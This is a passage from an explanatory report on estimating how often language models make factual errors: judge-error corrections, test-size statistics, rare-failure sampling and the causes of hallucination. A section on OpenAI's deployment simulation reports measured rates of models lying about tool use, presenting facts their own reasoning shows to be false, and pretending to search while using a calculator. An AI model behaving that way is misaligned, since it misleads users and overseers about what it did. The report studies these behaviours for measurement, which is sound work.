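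Rewarding the number of supported claims also encourages a model to pad its answers with true but irrelevant statements. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with five published methods for improving factuality. One method rewarded every supported claim, relevant or not, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the request. Across all the methods that gave long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points. Changing the source of evidence, the value of K or the judge model moved the scores more than any of the five methods did, so a small gain on a metric like this is weak evidence that a model has become more reliable.

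### From wrong claims to wrong answers

A reader may care less about the share of wrong claims than about whether an answer contains any. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability that an answer with k claims contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At 1% per claim and 30 claims, this is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%.

| Wrong claims | Answers with an error, 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
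|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

To keep errors out of 95% of its 30-claim answers, a model would need a claim error rate of about 0.17%.

Errors are rarely independent. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned. Facts late in a biography were also less accurate than early ones, and Min and colleagues suggest that this is partly because one mistake leads to others. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, career and date of death all wrong.

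When errors cluster, a smaller share of answers contains one. Suppose that 100 answers have 30 claims each and that 30 of the 3,000 claims are wrong. If the errors are spread at random, about 26 answers will contain at least one. If they come in groups of five, each in a different answer, only six will. The share can range from 1%, if all the errors are in one answer, to 30%, if no answer has more than one.

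The average can also hide much worse results for some users. Suppose 90% of questions concern well-known people, with 0.2% of claims wrong, and 10% concern obscure people, with 8.2% wrong. The overall claim error rate is still 1%. About 14% of all answers contain an error, but the share is 6% for well-known people and 92% for obscure ones. Someone who studies minor historical figures would find the model almost useless for writing biographies without checking them. Where possible, testers should count the answers that contain an error rather than calculate their share from the claim error rate.

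Some professional tests fail a whole document for one serious error. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, supplies 120 private tasks for Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. Three judge models check each document against a list of criteria and the task's source files. A document with one material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, gets no credit even if it meets every criterion.

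The top system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, meets 94.4% of individual criteria but earns full credit on only 20.8% of tasks. Most of the lost credit comes from missed criteria rather than hallucinations, since it averages only 0.03 material hallucinations per task, which means at most about 3% of documents contain one. If criteria were independent, a system with a 94.4% pass rate would meet all of them on about 21% of tasks with 27 criteria each. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets more criteria, 96.0%, but averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task and earns full credit on 8.9%.

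Claude Fable 5.2 leads the short-answer test AA-Omniscience v1.1, but on the legal test it averages 0.75 material hallucinations per task at its maximum setting, compared with 0.06 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its own maximum. The legal test measures grounding in supplied files rather than recall, so a model's rank on short factual questions is a poor guide to how often it will make things up in a long document.

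### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge model is an imperfect oracle, and two numbers describe its errors. Here, sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, and specificity is the share of true claims that it passes. The claims it flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

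true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Suppose a judge flags 5% of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The true rate of false claims is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. Out of 1,000 claims, 23 are false, and the judge flags 21 of them. It also flags 29 of the 977 true claims, so most of its 50 flags are false alarms. If each answer contains 30 independent claims, 79% of answers would contain an error at the uncorrected 5% rate, compared with about 50% at the corrected rate.

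To estimate sensitivity and specificity, testers need a calibration set, a sample of claims that people have also labelled. When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on specificity. In the example above, a specificity of 0.96 would give a true error rate of 1.2%, and 0.98 would give 3.4%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports similar figures for a real judge. GPT-5.4, deciding whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The specificity came from 91 correct decisions out of 94, which is compatible with a true value from about 0.91 to 0.99. Across that range, 5% of claims flagged could mean a true error rate from zero to about 4.5%.

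The formula returns a negative rate whenever the judge flags a smaller share of claims than its false-alarm rate, which is 3% in the worked example. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates for a set of film recommendations were negative, because the specificity estimate was based on only three labelled items.

The correction formula is also unreliable when the judge misses most errors. In one version of the checker that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-4o-mini passed 95% of supported sentences but flagged only 16% of unsupported ones. The formula's denominator is then about 0.11, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate shifts the result by about nine points. Searching again for evidence on the doubtful parts raised the share of unsupported sentences flagged to 52%, while 89% of supported ones still passed. *Catching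 One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for a live transaction system that found only about a fifth of the defects. In one batch it flagged nothing, so the corrected count was also zero, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on the calibration set and on the claims being tested. That is doubtful when the model under test changes, since Min and colleagues found that the best judge for one system was not the best for another. Testers can instead start from the error rate people found in the calibration set and adjust it by the difference in how often the judge flags claims in the two sets. For example, if people find 2.5% of calibration claims false, and the judge flags 5.5% of those claims and 5.0% of the claims being tested, the estimate is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026)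 describes a version called PPI++, which scales the adjustment to reduce random error.

Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so 3,000 claims from 100 answers carry less information than 3,000 unrelated claims. Testers should therefore calculate the margin of error by resampling whole answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* similarly resamples whole papers. None of these corrections shows which individual flags are wrong, so they cannot improve a checker that has to stop false answers before users see them.

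### When the human labels are wrong

Calibration treats human labels as the truth, but people often disagree about whether a claim is supported. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, expert agreement on claims was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, experts could differ over whether the evidence justified saying that "most states" openly criticise the structure of the UN Security Council. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotator agreement was similarly low, at 0.30 on whether scientific claims were factual and 0.29 on which claims were worth checking.

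*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether judge models or human labels were right when the two conflicted. The researchers used two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, in which experts had marked whether each summary agreed with its article. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the same summaries. Two people then reviewed all 41 conflicts in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

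When the two models agreed with each other but not with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of the QAGS-C cases and 87% of the SummEval cases. When only one model disagreed with the label, they sided with Gemini about three-quarters of the time, but with GPT-5 Mini in only 8% and 30% of cases. With the revised labels, accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% for Gemini and from 86.0% to 90.2% for GPT-5 Mini, which widened the gap between them from 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points.

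The reviewers were two of the study's authors, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote that included both models' verdicts settled the label. They did not review summaries on which both models' verdicts matched the original label, so errors common to all three remained. A fairer test would hide the source of each verdict and include a random sample of the cases where all three agreed.

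## Estimating the failure rate in real use

A benchmark score describes how a model answers the benchmark's questions. To estimate how often the model will be wrong in use, a tester needs questions that follow the operational profile, a stated oracle, independent trials and an unchanging version of the service. Zhao argues that reliability is therefore a property of a model and its users together. The quiz writer and the nurse, for example, had different failure rates with the same model.

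### From a test result to a claim about use

Zhao gives the example of a customer-support chatbot that handles billing disputes. The company will accept a version only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of these conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice or disclosure of private account details. In Zhao's invented test, 1.8% of conversations fail, but the 95% upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the company rejects the version. The true rate may still be below 2.5%, but the test was too small to establish that. If the observed failure rate stayed at 1.8%, about 1,400 independent conversations would bring the bound below 2.5%.

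NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. People disagree about the test's conditions. It found that 14% of the answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

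Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been switched off. A company's own chat product can add instructions, search and filters that outside programmers don't get, so a failure rate measured on one interface may not hold for the other. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the objection is weak in this case.

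The 14% would match voters' experience only if voters asked questions like those in the test and spread them over the seven chatbots as the testers did. Someone who uses only one chatbot needs that chatbot's own rate. The figures also go out of date quickly, since Microsoft said it had already improved Copilot's election answers.

Zhao defines a model's version to include its weights, the developer's standing instructions, the sampling settings, the search system, the filters and the routing of requests between models. A change to any of these can make earlier evidence less relevant, as can a change in how much the model reasons before it answers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for its GPT-6 Astra model gave the highest score from any effort setting, which may have come from a setting that most users don't get.

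### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose that a tester draws n independent questions from the operational profile and the model answers them all correctly. If its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 correct answers in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that the PFD is below about 1%.

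The safety standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which provide a scale for judging such numbers. For a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, each level is a range of average probability of failure on demand (PFD), counting only dangerous failures.

| Level | PFD band | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence that the PFD is below the top of the band |
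|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Passing such a test would not qualify a model for a SIL, because a chatbot answers questions far more often than once a year and the standard requires much more than test results. The table only shows that each further level takes ten times as many tests.

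These are also the smallest possible tests, because they allow no failures. A model with a PFD of 0.5%, half the SIL 2 limit, would answer 299 questions without a failure only 22% of the time. A test that allows one failure needs about 473 questions.

The *DeepFact* checker costs about $35 for a long answer with 30 claims, so checking 29 such answers would cost about $1,000 and checking 29,956 would cost over $1 million. The checker also disagreed with specialists on about one claim in six, so it would report failures even if every answer were correct.

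The 3/n rule assumes independent questions, and test questions often come in groups. Suppose that 2,000 answers come from 100 source documents, with 20 questions on each. If the model misreads a document, it may get several of its questions wrong. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if answers within a group are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With groups of m answers:

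effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 2,000 answers carry about as much information as 300 independent ones. If none of the 2,000 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1%, rather than the 0.15% it would be if they were all independent.

Writing more questions about the same 100 documents hardly helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed 100/0.3, or about 333. To match 2,000 independent answers with 20 questions per document, the tester would need 670 documents and 13,400 questions.

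### Combining evidence from different kinds of question

A tester may have thousands of questions on some subjects and very few on others. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues designed HIP-LLM (hierarchical imprecise probability for large language models) for this case. It estimates both the PFD and R(n, π), the probability of completing n tasks from the operational profile π without failure. HIP-LLM divides the tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. It uses results from one subdomain to inform the estimates for others in the same domain, but treats separate domains as independent.

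Take a simplified example from medicine. A model answers 19 of 20 questions about drug doses correctly, which suggests a failure rate of 5%, but the sample is tiny. On other medical questions, it is right about 98% of the time. The method combines the two sources:

estimated success rate = (ν × 0.98 + 19) / (ν + 20)

ν is the weight given to results from the rest of the domain, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier tests. With ν = 50, the estimated failure rate for dose questions is 2.9%. If there were 2,000 dose questions, the other medical results would barely change the estimate.

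The estimate is 4.0% with ν = 10 and 2.3% with ν = 200, and the tester may have no good reason to choose one value of ν. HIP-LLM treats both ν and the domain average as uncertain. The tester supplies ranges for the numbers that describe this uncertainty, and the method reports the lowest and highest results they allow, which is why its name includes "imprecise". A wide range shows that the conclusion depends on the tester's assumptions, which a single estimate would hide.

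HIP-LLM then averages the subdomain estimates to get a figure for each domain, weighting them by how often each kind of question comes up. It averages the domain figures in the same way. The weights can themselves be uncertain.

Sharing evidence between subdomains is risky if they differ more than the tester assumed. If dose questions are much harder than other medical questions, the easier ones will make the estimated failure rate for doses too low. The assumption that domains are independent is also doubtful, since a faulty update could damage answers on both law and coding. The method also assumes that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude long-running agents, whose earlier actions affect later tasks.

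### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Two 1993 papers argued that testing alone can't show that software meets the most demanding safety targets. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average time to the first failure to 114 years.

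Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with evidence. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely and the assessor then sees N trials without a failure, the probability that the next N will also be free of failures is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), or about one half. This formula follows from the textbook model that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use as a baseline. A language model that has answered 1,000 questions correctly therefore has about an even chance of making a mistake in the next 1,000.

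Showing that a language model fails no more than once in a billion answers would take about three billion answers, all of them correct. A popular chatbot may produce that many in a few days, but somebody would have to check each one, and at one minute per answer this would take about 5,700 years of continuous work. An automatic checker would need a false-alarm rate well below one in a billion, or its false alarms would outnumber the model's errors.

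Assessors of conventional software may have other evidence, such as how carefully the developers worked, whether anyone has proved parts of the program correct, and how similar products performed. Bayesian methods can include this evidence, but few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference in a 2011 paper on conservative claims about software. With this method, the assessor states only one or two beliefs and then uses the worst prior that fits them.

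Suppose that an assessor wants to be 95% confident that the PFD is below 1 in 1,000, and already has confidence θ that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the PFD is either exactly 1 in 10,000 or just above 1 in 1,000. After n correct answers:

confidence = θ × 0.9999^n / (θ × 0.9999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.999^n)

With θ = 80%, the assessor needs about 1,730 correct answers, compared with 2,995 from testing alone. With θ = 90%, about 830 are enough. With θ = 50%, the assessor needs about 3,270, so such a weak belief doesn't save any work under worst-case assumptions.

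At θ = 95% the assessor needs no tests at all, which shows the limit of the method. More ambitious claims depend more on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini argued that an assessor who can test flight software for only a small fraction of its required lifetime has to believe almost the whole claim before testing. Evidence for such a belief is hard to find for a language model, because developers can't trace most answers to a specification, and good results from the previous version may not carry over to a retrained one.

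Researchers can still measure chatbots' error rates on ordinary factual questions. If 5% of answers are wrong, 1,000 independent answers give an estimate with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The 1993 argument applies to rare, severe errors and to using a model as a safety system.

### Finding rare failures with fewer tests

Some models fall between those extremes, failing perhaps once in several thousand questions. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to estimate such rates with fewer tests than random sampling needs. "Five nines" means 99.999% correct, or one failure in 100,000. Estimating a failure rate that low by random sampling takes about ten million tests if the standard error is to be a tenth of the rate.

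Kim and colleagues used templates made from school arithmetic problems. In one, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. A program can change the names, numbers and fractions and calculate the right answer each time. Each template produced about 100,000 questions. Three fairly small models answered each question many times, and the researchers counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong or there was a tie.

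The failures were concentrated on a few inputs. In the juggling template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, involved the fraction 2/7. In the example above, it answered 12 blue golf balls instead of the correct 24. In a template about making coffee, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct occurred when the ratio of sugar to water ended in one cup. The model then converted cups to teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for.

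A tester who knows where failures concentrate can sample those questions more often and correct for having done so. Kim and colleagues used a procedure called the cross-entropy method to find them:

1. Draw questions at random, with every value equally likely, and record the failures.
2. Calculate how often each value appears among the failures, and move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
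3. Draw new questions with the new probabilities, and repeat for ten rounds in all.
4. Mix the result with the original distribution, so that every question keeps some chance of selection.

The final estimate uses importance sampling, which gives each failure a weight equal to its probability under the original distribution P divided by its probability under the new distribution Q:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of P(z)/Q(z) over all failures z

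Suppose that 1% of the questions contain the fraction 2/7, that the model fails on 2% of those, and that it never fails on the rest. The true failure rate is 0.02%. A random sample of 10,000 questions would contain about two failures, too few for a useful estimate. If the tester instead makes half of the 10,000 questions contain 2/7, the model will fail on about 100. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is 100 × 0.02/10,000, which is 0.02% again. Random sampling would need about 500,000 questions for the same precision.

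In this example, a single failure on a question without 2/7 would have a weight of 1.98 and double the estimate. The method is efficient when it has found where nearly all the failures are, but its estimates can be unstable if it has missed some.

Kim and colleagues counted how many tests each method needed to reach the same precision, including those used in the search. The reduction in tests ranged from none to a factor of 156, and in most cases was more than twofold. It was largest when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered by a majority vote of 16 answers, on a template where 81% of its failures involved an area of 35. With a vote of four, the reduction on the same template almost disappeared, because more of the failures were random slips that could happen on any question.

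On one template, with a vote over 16 answers, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct 0.0614%. Both are more than 99.9% accurate, and a test of 1,000 questions would probably have found no failures in either, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often. Both rates are far above the five-nines level of 0.001%. On a few templates, some models had no failures in a million simulated votes, which puts an upper bound of 0.00053% on their failure rate. To save computation, Kim and colleagues drew these votes from 16 to 40 stored answers per question instead of generating new answers for each vote.

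The same savings may not hold for facts. A factual version would need a large set of questions whose answers a program could look up, such as the birth dates of people in a database, and features that predict failure. One promising feature is how often texts mention a person, since biographies of obscure people contain far more errors. But getting one person's birthday wrong does little to predict an error on the next person's, so the failures may be too scattered for a large saving. The sampling would also have to be based on what users ask, whereas the arithmetic study gave every variant equal weight. The answer key would have to be extremely accurate. A program can calculate the answer to an arithmetic question, but a database with errors in 0.1% of its dates could not be used to measure a failure rate of 0.03%.

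### Measurements from deployment

A developer with millions of users already has a sample of the operational profile. OpenAI has used its ChatGPT conversations to measure errors on ordinary traffic, to build a test from conversations users had flagged as wrong, and to predict how a new model will behave.

In the system card for GPT-5, a report on safety and testing that OpenAI published in August 2025, it compared two new models with their predecessors. Using ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on, OpenAI reported these rates:

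| Model | Incorrect claims, as a share of all claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5-thinking, its successor | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5-main, its successor | 9.6% | 11.6% |

These rates are close to what a user would want to know, though they describe models that were more than a year old by late 2026. GPT-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response. If its errors had been independent, 29% of responses would have contained at least one error. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so many of the errors must have been minor or clustered in the same responses.

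OpenAI's later system cards, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), test for hallucinations on a harder set of conversations, in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns against reading the absolute rates as estimates for ordinary use, where errors are much less common.

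Testing models on errors collected from one of them biases the comparison against that model. Suppose that two models each answer 5% of questions wrongly, and that their errors are independent. If testers collect the first model's errors and ask both models those questions again, the first will do very badly and the second will be wrong only about 5% of the time, although the two are equally reliable. A fall in repeated errors therefore partly reflects how OpenAI chose the conversations. This matters less when neither model being compared produced the flagged errors. Errors that users didn't notice are also missing, and these may be the most harmful.

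*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes deployment simulation, a method OpenAI developed to predict rates of unwanted behaviour before a model's release. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A judge model labels these replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. After release, the researchers apply the same labels to real replies and compare the rates.

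This keeps the test questions close to real use, and the model is unlikely to identify them as a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from an evaluation, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with almost all items from conventional benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means predicting 15 or about 7. The worst errors were much larger, as the GPT-5.4 rates per 100,000 replies show.

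| Behaviour | Previous model's actual rate | Prediction for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" (using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. For the other three behaviours, the previous model's rate was a more accurate prediction. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was on average no more accurate than assuming no change, though it was closer for 8 of the 11 whose rate changed by at least half. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved, rather than to changes in what users asked. They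 expect better engineering to reduce these errors.

The fabricated-facts rate counts replies that present something as true when the model's own written reasoning indicates that it is not. The judge should not count ordinary factual errors, such as an honest mistake about how many moons a planet has. This is one reason the rate is only about 0.3% of replies, far below the rates of major errors that OpenAI reported in 2025.

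OpenAI also acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 system card that the judge for fabricated facts has lower precision, meaning that a larger share of the replies it flags are false alarms, but gives no figure. If the judge wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 replies that contained no fabricated facts, about 100 of the 322 flags per 100,000 replies would be false alarms.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI checked the simulation by running it on GPT-5.5, whose real behaviour OpenAI already knew. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, which includes fabricated facts. This check tests how realistic the simulation is but not whether it can predict a new model's behaviour. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier predictions for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

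Williams and colleagues left out conversations from business accounts, the developer interface and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, as well as chats with attached files. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. Outside researchers can run a version of the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but the average error rises from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

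OpenAI says deployment simulation could measure any property of a model's replies. Measuring ordinary factual errors would require replacing the judge that reads the model's reasoning with one that checks each claim against outside evidence, and then correcting the result for the new judge's mistakes.

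## Tracing errors to their sources

A model that gives 82 as the number of Saturn's moons may have learned the number from an old article, misread a newer one, or sampled a wrong token by chance. Each cause needs a different correction. To tell them apart, testers vary one suspected cause and keep everything else the same.

| Source of error | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| False or outdated training text | Search the training text for the false statement |
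| Fact seen too rarely in training | Train models on data in which the tester controls how often each fact appears |
| Fact stored but not recalled | Have the model complete the passage that contains the fact, then ask about the fact without the passage |
| False premise in the question | Ask whether the thing exists, then ask a question that presumes it does |
| Reasoning that builds on an early mistake | Replace the mistake and let the model continue |
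| Supplied evidence misread | Ask with a correct document, with a misleading one and with none |
| Random sampling | Ask the same question many times |

Outsiders can rarely run the first test, because most developers keep their training text private. OLMo, an open model, is an exception because anyone can search its pretraining text, Dolma.

### Why true training text still leads to errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves a lower bound on the error rate of a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained. The proof shows that a model good at generating true statements can also be used to judge whether a given statement is true, so generating is at least as hard as judging.

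1. Take all plausible statements of some kind. V is the set of true ones and E the set of false ones. The training text contains only statements from V.
2. Build a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are false statements drawn evenly from E.
3. Use the model as the judge. A statement passes if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements.
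4. Count the judge's mistakes. The model generates each false statement that passes with a probability above 1/|E|, so these add directly to its error rate. The true statements that fail have low probabilities, which add up to at most |V|/|E|. If the model is calibrated, the rest of the probability that belonged to them has gone to false statements.

The result is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

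The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements that pass and their total probability in the training text.

Suppose a training text mentions 1,000 people's birthdays equally often. A model has learned 800 of them and, for each of the other 200 people, spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364,000 false statements, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Each learned birthday has a probability of 1/1,000, which is above the threshold, and each date for the other people has a probability of 1/365,000, which is just below it. The judge therefore rejects 200 true birthdays and makes no other mistakes, so its misclassification rate is 10%. With δ at zero, the bound is 20% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

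### The singleton rate

Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much a sample, such as a training text, leaves out. If 20% of the observations in a sample are of things seen exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be something new is also about 20%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies this to questions and calls the share seen exactly once the singleton rate. For example, a person's birthday might appear only in an obituary. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

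The singleton rate is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by the number of training examples rather than the number of people. If six of ten examples give Einstein's birthday, two give Marie Curie's, and the remaining two give two other people's, the singleton rate is 2/10, even though half of the four people appear only once.

With N training examples and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, the bound holds with 99% probability:

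error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. With a million examples, the next term is 11.8 points. Subtracting both from a singleton rate of 20% gives a guaranteed error rate of at least about 8%. With a billion examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 19%. No general bound can be much stronger. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which published the first version of the bound, describes a calibrated program that memorises its training facts, guesses at random otherwise, and has an error rate close to the bound.

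The bound assumes that the training text has no errors and that its questions have the same distribution as users' questions. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which no pattern predicts and which can be written only one way. Finally, it assumes that the model is calibrated, which is plausible after pretraining because any simple rescaling of its probabilities that improved calibration would also improve the training score. Later training often breaks this calibration, so the bound doesn't apply to a finished chatbot. Such a chatbot could decline every question it can't answer, although most tests reward guessing.

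Missing facts are only one cause of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked in ten trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3. A model receives text as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and found one D.

### Tests of the bound and objections to it

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared. They trained very simple models, which choose each word based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose. The exact relationship varied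 so much between models that a chatbot's error rate can't be calculated from the singleton rate.

In one experiment with language models trained on biographies, repeating as few as 5% of the training examples cut hallucinations by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. The repetition makes a model overconfident about facts it has learned well, so it generates fewer new statements.

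Miscalibration helps only to that extent. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that the deciding factor in this framework is how often a model produces statements that aren't in its training text. A model that produces such statements will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data can't eliminate the false statements as long as the model keeps producing new ones.

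This result depends on the original framework's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that under this assumption a model could almost never discover anything. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but a chemist can tell that some untested compounds are more promising than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then counted exact matches with results newer than the models' training data. Models trained on more singletons made more discoveries. If half of the promising candidates are true, such a model produces about one false statement for every discovery, so a developer who suppresses new statements removes the discoveries along with the errors.

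The bound concerns facts the model has had no chance to learn. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models also fail when they have the facts they need. Its 2,925 questions, published in July 2026, are about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both, then adds a fact that rules one out. In the simplest example, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the options are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still choose Einstein because so many texts connect him with relativity.

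Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models got between 2.5% and 37.2% of the questions wrong when the options were only names. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding facts separately, and the models made many errors even when they had the facts right. In another 500 questions about everyday life, the obvious choice, such as walking to a car wash 50 metres away, was impossible. Gemini got 3.6% of these wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

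Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a mathematical model in which the rest of the question doesn't affect which of the two options the language model chooses. That can't be true in general, because the best configuration got 97.5% of the scientist questions right. The questions are also designed to mislead, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. But the separate questions show that some wrong answers have a cause other than missing knowledge.

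### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google measured how common this is using WikiProfile, a benchmark they built from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each fact. For the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question is where Oasis played their first gig, and a reverse question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

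- Two questions test whether the model has encoded the fact, meaning stored it. The model sees the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it.
- Four questions test whether the model knows the fact. Two are direct and two are reverse, in different wordings and without the Wikipedia text.
- Four are multiple-choice versions, which test whether the model recognises the answer.

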